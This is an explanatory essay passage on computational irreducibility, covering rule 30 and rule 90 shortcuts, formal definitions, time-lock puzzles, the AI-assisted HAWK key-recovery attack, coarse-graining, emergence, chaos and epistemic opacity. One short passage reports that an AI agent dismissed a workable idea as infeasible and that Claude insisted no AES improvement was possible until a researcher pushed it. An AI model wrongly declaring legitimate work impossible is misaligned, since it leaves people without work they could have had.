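Even if the principle is true, irreducibility doesn't strictly follow. A universal system can perform any computation from a suitable starting point, but it may be easy to predict from other starting points. Rule 110, for example, turns a row of zeros into another row of zeros forever. Machines that can compute the same things can also differ in speed. The one-tape palindrome machine gives the same answers as the two-tape one but is far slower. The irreducibility of any particular process is therefore a further conjecture that needs its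 own evidence. It is also a claim about exact outcomes, so a coarse-grained description of the same process may still be predictable.

### A shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90 adds a cell's two neighbours and writes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. If the pattern starts from a single 1, a cell in row $n$ is therefore 1 when an odd number of routes lead to it from the starting cell, where a route moves one cell left or right at each step. A route that ends $x$ cells to the right of the start must take $k = (n + x)/2$ steps to the right. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such routes, because this binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $k$ of the $n$ steps go right. If $n + x$ is odd, no route reaches the cell, so it is 0.

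These coefficients can have hundreds of thousands of digits, but all that matters is whether they are odd. A theorem of Édouard Lucas gives a quick test. The coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ is odd exactly when $n$, written in binary, has a 1 in every position where $k$ has a 1. Nersissian (2026) uses this theorem throughout *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*.

Take the cell 49,600 places to the right of the start in row one million. Here $k = (1{,}000{,}000 + 49{,}600)/2 = 524{,}800$:

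```
n = 11110100001001000000
k = 10000000001000000000
```

Each 1 in $k$ is below a 1 in $n$, so the cell is 1. Two places further right, $k$ is 524,801, which ends in 1 in binary while $n$ ends in 0, so that cell is 0. Comparing 20 pairs of digits replaces up to a trillion updates. The same test also shows that row one million contains exactly 128 ones among its 2,000,001 cells, because $n$ has seven 1s and so $2^7 = 128$ values of $k$ pass.

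The shortcut works because rule 90 only adds, so contributions that arrive by different routes don't affect each other. In the same notation, with sums reduced to 0 if even and 1 if odd, rule 30 is

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left} + \text{cell} + \text{right} + \text{cell} \times \text{right}.$$

Without its last term, the product, rule 30 would be rule 150, which has a shortcut too. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives one for the column next to the centre. With rows numbered from 1, a cell in that column is 1 if its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. The product in rule 30 makes the effect of one cell depend on the value of another, so nobody can work out the contributions separately and add them up.

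### What is known about rule 30

In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern that rule 30 produces from a single 1. In November 2026, MathWorld's *Rule 30* still listed the prizes without a solution.

| Question about the centre column | Evidence | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stay free of any repeating cycle forever? | No cycle in the first billion steps | It never becomes constant |
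| Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run? | 500,025,038 ones in the first billion steps | Nothing |
| Does finding the $n$th cell take at least about $n$ steps? | Wolfram knew of no method much better than $n^2$ | Nothing |

There has been more progress on the question about cycles than on the others. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can settle into a cycle. Her proof uses the fact that, in rule 30, a cell's current and next values and its right neighbour together determine its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left, one after another. Suppose that two adjacent columns both repeat every $p$ steps from some row onwards. Then every column further left must do the same. But a column far enough to the left still holds only 0s for more than $p$ steps after that row, because the pattern hasn't reached it yet. It would therefore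 have to stay at 0 forever, but the edge of the pattern eventually puts a 1 in it.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out cycles of length one, in which a column keeps the same value forever. If a column stayed at 1, the column to its left would have to stay at 0, and Jen's result rules out two such columns side by side. If a column stayed at 0, its left and right neighbours would have to match at every step. Condrey proves that this requires a pattern of alternating 0s and 1s that extends forever to the left, which no finite starting pattern can produce. In rule 90, by contrast, the centre cell stays at 0 forever if the starting pattern has a 1 on each side of it. No one has yet ruled out cycles of length two or more for rule 30.

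Some parts of rule 30's pattern have shortcuts. The cell seven places in from the right-hand edge repeats every 32 rows, so the first 32 rows are enough to find it in row one million. All the diagonals parallel to that edge repeat, but Nersissian proves that their periods grow without limit, and that the $m$th diagonal has a period of at least about $m/2$. This doesn't show whether the centre column has a shortcut, because that column crosses a new diagonal at every step.

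The first billion cells contain 50,076 more 1s than 0s. This is unremarkable, since a billion fair coin tosses would typically give a difference of around 32,000. If the starting row is random, it is easy to prove that 0s and 1s are equally likely. Flipping the leftmost starting cell that affects a later cell always flips the later cell, so if that starting cell is a fair coin toss, the later cell is too. The proof doesn't apply to a starting row with a single 1, because that row isn't random.

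Wolfram also gives a reason not to rely too much on long runs. He searched for automata with misleading beginnings and found one with four colours whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps, then stays at a single value for at least the next million.

Of Wolfram's prize questions about rule 30, the one closest to irreducibility asks whether the work needed to find the centre cell of row $n$ must grow at least as fast as $n$. A simulation can ignore cells too far out to affect the centre cell, which leaves about $n^2/2$ updates, or half a trillion for row one million. Wolfram strongly suspects that the centre column is irreducible. He tried statistical tests and neural networks on it and found no regularity. For years his company's software used rule 30 to generate random numbers, and no user reported a genuine failure of randomness. But proving that the work must grow at least as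 fast as $n$ would still leave room for a method much faster than simulation, perhaps one that takes a few million steps for row one million.

### Pinning down the definition

Wolfram's informal idea combines two claims, that a predictor can't save time and that it can't skip the earlier states. The digits of π show why these claims are different. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the $n$th digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a distant binary digit without computing those before it, but Wolfram points out that the work still grows at least as fast as $n$.

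Zwirn and Delahaye looked for a definition that covers both claims. They first tried measuring the complexity of an automaton's states, but an automaton that is easy to predict can pass this test. The *algorithmic complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An automaton could be called irreducible if its $n$th row is always more complex than the number $n$ by some fixed amount. If an automaton adds a 1 at each end of its row at every step, its $n$th row is $2n + 1$ ones. A program that prints this row needs to contain $n$ and a few instructions, so the row can be more complex than $n$ by the required amount.

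The next attempt used *logical depth*, a measure introduced by Charles Bennett, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. If the depth of the $n$th row grows like $n^2$, the row seems to contain the results of a long computation. The measure fails for processes with short outputs. Each cell in rule 30's centre column is 0 or 1, and the shortest program for it is "print 0" or "print 1", which is short and runs quickly. Both measures also allow a different program for each row, while a prediction method must be a single program that works for every $n$.

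That requirement excludes stored answers. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of the centre column in 125 megabytes, and anyone with the file can look up cell 700,000,000 much faster than a simulation could reach it. But someone had to run the automaton to make the file, and it doesn't include cell 1,000,000,001. A finite program can't store infinitely many answers, so it has to compute all but finitely many of them.

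Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition compares a predictor with the fastest possible simulation, which takes $T(n)$ steps to go through the states up to state $n$. Call a machine a near-simulation if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to state $n$, it writes pieces of data $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_{n-1}$ in that order.
- One fixed program can turn each $r_i$ into the true state $i$ within $F(i)$ steps, where $F(n)$ becomes negligible compared with $T(n)/n$, the average time per state, as $n$ grows.

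A process is irreducible if every machine that computes state $n$ for all $n$ is a near-simulation, meaning that it passes through near-copies of all the earlier states.

Therefore, no method can be substantially faster than simulation. Any machine that computes every state of an irreducible process can be modified to pause each time it writes some $r_i$ and convert $r_i$ into the true state. The modified machine is a full simulation, so it takes at least about $T(n)$ steps. Since the conversions add negligible time in total, the original machine must take nearly as long.

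Taken literally, the definition is too strict for whole rows of an automaton like rule 30. For whole rows, $T(n)$ is about $n^2$, so a conversion would have to take far fewer than $n$ steps. But a program could simulate rule 30 while storing every row with its 0s and 1s swapped, and swapping one row back would take about $2n$ steps. This program still simulates rule 30, but it doesn't count as a near-simulation. The definition works better for single cells, such as those in the centre column. Zwirn (2013) later revised the definitions in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* to make them more robust.

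Zwirn and Delahaye did not prove that any specific process is irreducible. They list rules 30 and 110 as candidates (their table of automata misprints rule 30 as rule 90). They also suggest the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials and the prime numbers, but these three have shortcuts. A machine that computes $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ by doubling has to write a million numbers, with about 150 billion digits in total. Repeated squaring takes only about 20 stages, because $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is the square of $2^{500{,}000}$, which is the square of $2^{250{,}000}$, and so on. Zwirn makes the same point about powers of 3 in his 2013 paper. There are also fast methods for computing a factorial, by multiplying its factors in a convenient order, and for counting primes without listing them.

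### What is proved

Some computations provably need a minimum amount of time. Zwirn and Delahaye state the time hierarchy theorem for Turing machines with two tapes. If $f(n)$ is greater than $n$ and $g(n)$ grows faster than $\log n$, there are yes-or-no questions that such a machine can answer within about $f(n)g(n)$ steps but that no such machine can answer within about $f(n)$. For instance, some questions take more than order $n^2$ steps but no more than order $n^2 \log^2 n$.

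The proof adds a time limit to the argument about the halting problem. A program $N$ takes a number $i$ as input and runs program $T_i$ on $i$ for at most $f(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input. If $T_i$ answers "yes" within the limit, $N$ answers "no"; otherwise $N$ answers "yes". Any program that always finishes within the limit disagrees with $N$ on its own number, so no such program can give the same answers as $N$ on every input. $N$ always finishes, and it takes only a little longer than the limit because it has to simulate $T_i$ and count the steps.

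Zwirn and Delahaye use this theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, one that can run any program, by more than a factor of order $\log^2 n$. A much faster universal machine would speed up every program, including those that the theorem shows can't go faster. So no single predictor can return every program's result far sooner than running the program would.

This theorem is the firmest support for Wolfram's idea, but it doesn't show whether rule 30 has a shortcut. It proves only that *some* programs have no large shortcut, and its example is a program built to have none. "Faster" also has to mean faster by more than a constant factor, because a Turing machine can always be sped up by a constant factor by packing several tape cells into a single symbol. Zwirn adds that some artificial problems have no fastest program, since for each program that solves them there is another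 that is much faster. He assumes that the processes he is interested in aren't like that.

Wolfram notes that nearly all known lower bounds for explicit problems are weak, requiring only the time needed to read the input. For the centre cell in row one million of rule 30, the input is the row number, which has 20 binary digits. Nobody has proved even this bound for the centre column, because nobody has ruled out that the column eventually alternates between 0 and 1, in which case the last digit would be enough. As far as anyone has proved, computing that cell could take anywhere from a handful of steps to half a trillion.

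### Shortcuts that only some people have

Cryptographers have found a use for processes that are slow to run. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to "send information into the future" by encrypting a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. Their puzzle also uses repeated squaring, but keeps only remainders.

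The setter chooses two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$, a starting number $a$ and a number of rounds $t$. To solve the puzzle, start with $a$ and $t$ times in a row square the current number and keep the remainder on division by $n$. The result is

$$a^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

*Time-lock puzzles* (Corduan, 2023) explains that the puzzle's setter adds the result of a series of squarings to the key of the encrypted message and publishes the sum. Anyone who finishes the squarings can subtract their result from the sum to recover the key. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one.

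The setter can avoid the wait by replacing the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. This works when $a$ shares no factor with $n$, because adding any multiple of $(p-1)(q-1)$ to the exponent then leaves the power's remainder on division by $n$ unchanged.

Suppose $n = 253$, $a = 2$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Someone who knows only these numbers faces a million squarings. The setter knows that $253 = 11 \times 23$, so $(p-1)(q-1) = 10 \times 22 = 220$. With about 20 squarings, the setter can work out that $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220. The answer is then the remainder when $2^{56}$ is divided by 253, which is 163. With numbers this small, anyone could factor 253 or notice that the results repeat every 20 rounds, but in a real puzzle $n$ has hundreds of digits.

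One person can therefore predict the outcome quickly and everyone else only slowly, although they all know the rules and the starting point. Irreducibility in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense depends instead on what programs exist. For any fixed $n$, a program with $p$ and $q$ written into it can predict the outcome quickly for every $t$, so the squarings are not irreducible. They are slow only for people who don't have that program. Anyone who factors $n$ can write it, but nobody has proved that factoring is the only way to skip the squarings, except for restricted classes of algorithms.

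### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography also gives some idea of how far to trust a failed search for shortcuts. A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that others can check the signatures but not forge them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with an Anthropic researcher, had found a much faster way to recover the secret key.

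HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians knew that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but not whether HAWK's lattice had one that could feasibly be found. Mythos found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from about $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic's published code should recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). The discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher involved was not an expert on lattices.

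Recovering a key means searching for a hidden input rather than running a process forward, so HAWK is not a counterexample to Wolfram's conjecture. But people were confident in HAWK for the same reason they are confident that rule 30 is irreducible: capable people had looked for a shortcut and not found one. HAWK had two years of review, much less than the four decades since Wolfram introduced rule 30, although the number of years is a poor measure of how hard anyone searched.

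The computation the attack requires still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of what made the scheme attractive.

Two AI agents looked into the key idea behind the shortcut, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. In a separate project on the AES cipher, Claude at first insisted that no improvement was possible. After a researcher encouraged it, Claude sped up the best known attack on a version with seven rounds instead of the usual ten by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack is still far too slow to use.

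## Approximate and statistical prediction

No one knows a quick way to work out the value of a particular distant cell in rule 30's centre column. But a prediction that between 49% and 51% of the first billion cells would be 1s would have been correct. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses this contrast to argue that lacking a shortcut does not make a process unpredictable.

### From "no shortcut" to "unpredictable"

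The argument has three premises:

1. On every available definition, irreducibility rules out prediction only by an extreme standard: for all cases, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision and certainty.
2. Prediction comes in degrees, so failing an extreme standard is compatible with doing well.
3. Even the best scientific predictions fail the extreme standards, and people still rightly call them successful.

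It follows that an irreducible process can be predictable in the sense that scientists care about.

Tabatabaei Ghomi supports the first premise by examining definitions of irreducibility. If irreducibility is a form of the halting problem, it rules out a single method that works for every case, but not several methods that each cover many cases. If it is defined by how fast the amount of computation grows, as in Zwirn and Delahaye, it compares methods only for large inputs. Suppose a dish starts with one bacterium, and every bacterium divides once per generation. Counting the new bacteria one at a time takes $2^n - 1$ additions for $n$ generations, while repeated doubling takes about $n$ steps. Yet an inefficient doubling program can be slower than one-at-a-time counting for the first ten generations or so.

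A third definition calls a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, as finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns is. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need $10^{62}$ centuries for 100 towns. That must be the time needed to try every route, because existing software finds the shortest one in seconds. The example still supports the argument, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases. Good approximate answers often take little computation, and an amoeba can find some of them.

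For the second premise, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced to grade weather forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(p_{ij} - E_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $r$ is the number of possible outcomes, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that forecast $i$ gave to outcome $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Four imaginary forecasters predict rain or sun on ten days, all of which turn out rainy:

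| Forecaster | Days right | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 | 100% | 2 |

Cautious's squared errors add up to $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ on a day when the forecast is right and $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$ on a day when it is wrong. Over six right days and four wrong ones, Cautious averages 0.48. Bold picks the same outcomes but scores 1.62 on each wrong day and averages 0.66. This is worse than the 0.5 that someone who knew nothing about the weather would score by saying 50% every day. In general, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time gets the best expected score by claiming 60% confidence.

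Nobody knows how to predict a single distant cell of rule 30 without running the simulation and get an average Brier score better than 0.5 (lower is better). The guess about the first billion cells, made with 99% confidence, would have scored 0.0002.

The argument refutes the inference from "irreducible" to "unpredictable", but its third premise fits some subjects better than others. That premise relies on examples such as astronomy and atomic clocks, where measurement is never exact and nobody expects it to be. In a formal process, exact answers are often available and sometimes necessary, as with the factors of RSA-896. The argument also shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out a good approximation, which someone would still have to find.

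### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Physicists find such approximations all the time. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly $10^{25}$ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the room do not. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, asked whether the same thing happens in the 256 elementary automata, where one can check every detail. Their procedure has three steps:

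1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells. Run the rule for $N$ steps on every possible pattern of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes.
2. Sort the $2^N$ possible blocks into a smaller number of groups, and give each group a colour. This step throws information away.
3. Check whether the colours of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next colour. If they do, the colours follow a cellular automaton of their own. If not, try another sorting or another block size.

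In symbols, if $f_A^N$ is $N$ steps of the original rule, $P$ assigns the colours and $f_B$ is the new rule, then for all blocks $x_1, x_2, x_3$

$$P\left(f_A^N(x_1, x_2, x_3)\right) = f_B\left(P(x_1), P(x_2), P(x_3)\right).$$

Running the new rule on the blurred picture must give exactly the same result as running the old rule and then blurring the picture. The method is approximate only because the colours leave out some detail.

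Rule 146 shows how much this can simplify prediction. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three cells and labelled a block 1 only if all three were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. This happens because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row, so every solid stretch loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new ones form. We can predict without simulation that a solid stretch of 300 cells will be gone after 150 steps, whatever surrounds it.

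This simplification loses information, because seven of the eight possible blocks now have the same colour. Swapping one of these seven for another in the starting row can change the detailed pattern over an area that grows forever, without changing any of the colours. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the lost information *relevant*, because the original automaton's future depends on it. They also found coarse-grainings that discard only irrelevant information. With blocks of six cells, rule 146 has two pairs of blocks whose differences die out within a few steps, so 62 colours are enough instead of 64. With blocks of eleven, 652 of the 2,048 block patterns are redundant. But these coarse-grainings keep all of the rule's long-run behaviour, so it stays as complicated as before, and a complex rule can become a simple one only by losing relevant information.

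Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. They suspected they had just run out of computing power, since there are about $2^{2^N}$ ways to sort blocks of $N$ cells into two colours. Song and Grochow (2020, *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*) wrote a search that stops checking a partial sorting as soon as it fails. This let them check every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, which would have taken about $10^{27}$ years with the older method. They found new coarse-grainings with blocks of five and six cells, but none with blocks of seven and none for the original 16 rules. It was still unknown whether rule 30 has a coarse-graining at some larger block size.

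The figure of 240 also includes some rather uninformative successes. The most famous is rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld had already reported in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that it coarse-grains to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. A cell becomes 0 only below 111, 100 or 000. If the middle 0 came from 111, the 1 on its left would need 011 above it, and the leftmost 0 would then need a pattern ending in 01, which gives 1. If the middle 0 came from 100 or 000, a similar contradiction arises on the right. If 01010 is coloured black and every other block of five white, the picture is therefore white forever after the first few steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this result trivial. Of the 56 coarse-grainings that Song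 and Grochow added, 32 are of this kind.

Other coarse versions are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. If we replace each pair of cells with one of three colours, for zero, one or two cars, the colours follow a rule of their own and show empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied a 14-colour universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its designers had left some entries in the rule table open. If those entries copy the old value, the automaton has a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version shows three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the computation around them.

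Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that nearly every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. They base this on samples of 10,000 random rules, in which the share with at least one impossible block approached 100% as the blocks grew. An impossible block guarantees only a coarse-graining to rule 0. A coarse rule can be as hard to predict as the original, in which case coarse-graining saves some work but gives no shortcut.

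### The case for weak emergence

Tabatabaei Ghomi's main targets are philosophers who use irreducibility to explain *emergence*, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that seems new compared with the parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. (*Varieties of Emergence* uses the same term for whatever is unexpected given the low-level rules, which makes it depend more on who is looking.)

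Bedau's main example comes from the Game of Life, John Conway's automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some starting patterns grow forever, such as a "glider gun", which repeatedly emits gliders, small groups of cells that travel across the grid. The R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, spreads irregularly, producing debris and gliders, and stops growing after 1,103 steps. Bedau knew of no way to find this out except by running it.

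This is a good reply to Tabatabaei Ghomi, because the question isn't extreme in any of the three ways. It concerns one starting pattern and is answered after 1,103 steps. It is also already coarse, since it is about the size of the whole pattern rather than the state of any cell, and the answer has no decimal places to drop. Someone could give a probability instead, but they still wouldn't know what this particular pattern does.

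Bedau's view also allows for statistical prediction. Most random starting grids soon produce a glider. One can run many of them, measure the proportion $k$ that do, and predict that a new random grid will produce a glider with probability $k$. For most individual grids, finding out whether a glider will appear still takes a simulation. Bedau admits that he has no proof that a simulation is necessary, which is the weak point in his argument. He relies on the fact that no one has found another way. This is evidence, but the attack on HAWK showed that such evidence is not always strong.

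*Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) claims that no one can derive emergent behaviour accurately and completely without simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that the theory becomes trivial if it requires exactness. Nobody can predict any physical system with perfect accuracy and completeness, so every physical system would count as emergent, including a pendulum.

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, has the best answer to the charge of triviality. He uses a theorem by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about collections of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule sets the signal from the number of machines in each state. If the rule treats all states alike, for example by sending 0 when every state is equally common, one can predict the system in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster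 than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the rule singles out particular states, prediction is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Assuming that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, which nobody had proved when Huneman wrote, the line between the two kinds of system doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

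I think that answer works for formal processes but not for physical systems such as pendulums. Some automata are easy to predict exactly and others are apparently very hard, so "exactly predictable without simulation" describes a non-trivial group of formal processes. As Tabatabaei Ghomi argues, no physical system fits that description. PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular system, such as the R pentomino, has to be simulated.

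Later versions of the theory include large-scale predictability. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, distinguishes a process's objective unpredictability from the predictions people can make at emergent levels. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, requires that the large-scale states have a shorter description than a full list of their details, since otherwise random noise could count as emergent. On these versions, defenders of weak emergence and Tabatabaei Ghomi agree about most of what people can predict, and disagree mainly about whether irreducibility explains anything.

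### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos also makes prediction fail, but for a different reason. The standard example is the logistic map, a one-line rule for a number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n).$$

(The general version has a constant $r$ in place of the 4.) Two starting values that differ by a thousandth soon have nothing to do with each other:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
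|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.043 |
| Second run | 0.301 | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.258 | 0.719 | 0.620 |

On average the error doubles at each step until it is as large as the range of $x$ itself. An error of $10^{-15}$, about as small as ordinary computer arithmetic allows, grows to $2^{50} \times 10^{-15} \approx 1.1$ after 50 steps. The number of steps for which a forecast stays useful, its *prediction horizon*, is roughly

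$$n \approx \log_2\left(\frac{\text{largest acceptable error}}{\text{initial error}}\right).$$

A measurement a thousand times more precise therefore buys only ten more steps.

One might expect such a process to have no shortcut, but it has an exact formula. Write the starting value as $x_0 = \sin^2(\pi\varphi)$. Because $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta)$, each step just doubles the angle, so

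$$x_n = \sin^2\left(2^n \pi\varphi\right).$$

The formula also explains why the forecast fails. Doubling a number written in binary shifts its digits one place to the left, and the digits before the point do not affect the sine squared. Each step therefore discards the first binary digit of $\varphi$ and moves the next one to the front. Someone who knows only the first 50 binary digits of $\varphi$ has none left after 50 steps, and the later values depend on digits they do not know.

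This problem does not arise if the starting point is known exactly. For example, if $\varphi = 1/7$, then $x_0 \approx 0.188$. Repeated doubling gives 2/7, 4/7 and 8/7, which is equivalent to 1/7, so the values repeat every three steps. Since 1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, $x_{1{,}000{,}000} = x_1 = \sin^2(2\pi/7) \approx 0.611$. A computer that instead applied the original rule a million times, rounding to 16 digits at each step, would depart from the cycle after fifty-odd steps and return a meaningless number.

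Rule 30's usual starting row, a single 1, is known exactly and its updates involve no rounding, but nobody has a formula for its later rows. Predicting it further ahead therefore takes a faster computer, not a better measurement, while the reverse is true of the logistic map. Bedau argues that chaos is only one source of weak emergence and that many complex systems are hard to predict without being chaotic.

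Some physical systems can be predicted only a short time ahead. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), no pinball player, however intelligent, can plan a shot that will bounce more than a few times before it returns. A skilled player can still do well by choosing shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table, which is often easier than predicting chaos. AI Impacts puts the limit for weather at about ten days, after which historical averages for the time of year do better than a detailed simulation.

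Long-run averages can be predictable even when a process is chaotic. In the logistic map, $x$ is below 1/4 exactly when the sine is between −1/2 and 1/2, which happens when the fractional part of $2^n\varphi$ is below 1/6 or above 5/6. For nearly every starting point, those fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, so $x$ spends exactly 1/3 of the time below 1/4. This calculation doesn't require measuring the starting point. There are exceptions, such as a run that starts at exactly 3/4 and stays there forever. Like the proof that rule 30 gives equal numbers of 0s and 1s from a random row, the result applies to a randomly chosen start and doesn't guarantee how any particular one will behave.

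Averages are not always predictable, though. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system that can become trapped in either of two separate regions. Its long-run average depends on which region it is in, although a coarse description can be enough to identify the region without following the system's path. AI Impacts adds that a system's statistics can themselves drift chaotically.

### "How often?" and "does this ever happen?"

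Safety often depends on whether something *ever* happens, and approximate and statistical predictions tend to fail on this question. Suppose the logistic map controls a machine that breaks if $x$ falls below $10^{-12}$. In a million steps from a random start, the chance of that is about 27%. One such visit lasts about twenty steps before $x$ climbs back above 1/4, so it changes the share of time spent below 1/4 by about 0.002 percentage points. Two runs can have the same average to four decimal places even though only one breaks the machine. Predicting which one will break it would require about a million binary digits of the starting point. Antihydra poses the same difficulty without any measurement error. Its odd and even values have been equally balanced so far, but this doesn't prove that it never halts.

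But some coarse descriptions answer the question. Rule 110 can run any program, and its reduction to rule 0 captures very little of what it computes, yet the reduction proves that 01010 will never appear after the start. The closed sets used to prove that millions of Busy Beaver machines never halt work similarly.

A coarse description can serve this purpose only if it gives dangerous states a different colour from safe ones, and if its present colours determine its future ones, or at least limit them enough to exclude the dangerous colour. The coarse description of rule 146 meets both conditions if the dangerous state is the block 111, because once the last such block has gone, none will return. It fails the first condition if the dangerous state is the block 101, because 101 has the same colour as 000.

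## Processes whose steps people cannot follow

People can follow rule 146 for a few rows with pencil and paper and see why its solid stretches shrink. They can't follow a climate model or a large neural network this way, because the computer takes far too many steps, and reading a few of them explains little. Philosophers of science call this *epistemic opacity*. Unlike the lack of a shortcut, it can still be a problem after the run finishes, because people can have the outcome and not know how it came about or whether to trust it.

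### Humphreys's definitions

Most later writers start from two definitions in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X if knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of X". Humphreys thinks computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no person or group can in practice examine every step. In his view, this first happened in the 1940s, when electronic computers began to derive results from theories without anyone seeing the intermediate steps.

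Whether a process is opaque depends on the agent and the time. A fridge is opaque to most of its owners but not to a good repairer, and a trainee may come to understand it after a few months. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on opacity disagree about who counts as an agent. Humphreys allows for machines that could follow science people can't, while others consider only humans, or only the people with a stake in a particular system.

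It is hard to say whether a process is opaque to a group. Someone who checked one update of rule 30 per second, eight hours a day for fifty years, would check about 500 million. The first million rows contain a trillion updates, enough for about 1,900 such careers. A much larger version of de Prony's team of calculators could therefore check them all, but no member would know more than a tiny fraction of the steps. Whether the process is opaque to the team depends on whether a team knows everything its members collectively know.

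Humphreys says less about which elements are relevant. He says this depends on the kind of process, and notes that a step in a proof may seem essential to one mathematician and trivial to another. Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that this creates a dilemma. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the model's climate at each date, a scientist can read them all in the output, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters, since people also use microscopes without knowing every detail of how they work.

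In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek revised the definition of opacity by treating a simulation as a long argument from assumptions to a result. They call it opaque if the agent can't survey every step. In Beisbart's summary, a process is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. It no longer matters how the steps are divided, because larger steps take longer to check. The idea comes from Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 discussion of the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough for any flat map. The proof needed a computer to examine more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to check in a reasonable time.

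The word "impossible" needs care too. Greif reads it as meaning that the agent has no realistic way past certain real-world limits, rather than that the knowledge is logically out of reach. People can sometimes get around those limits by changing the calculation, as San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, shows with a pendulum. Its angle $\theta$ obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0,$$

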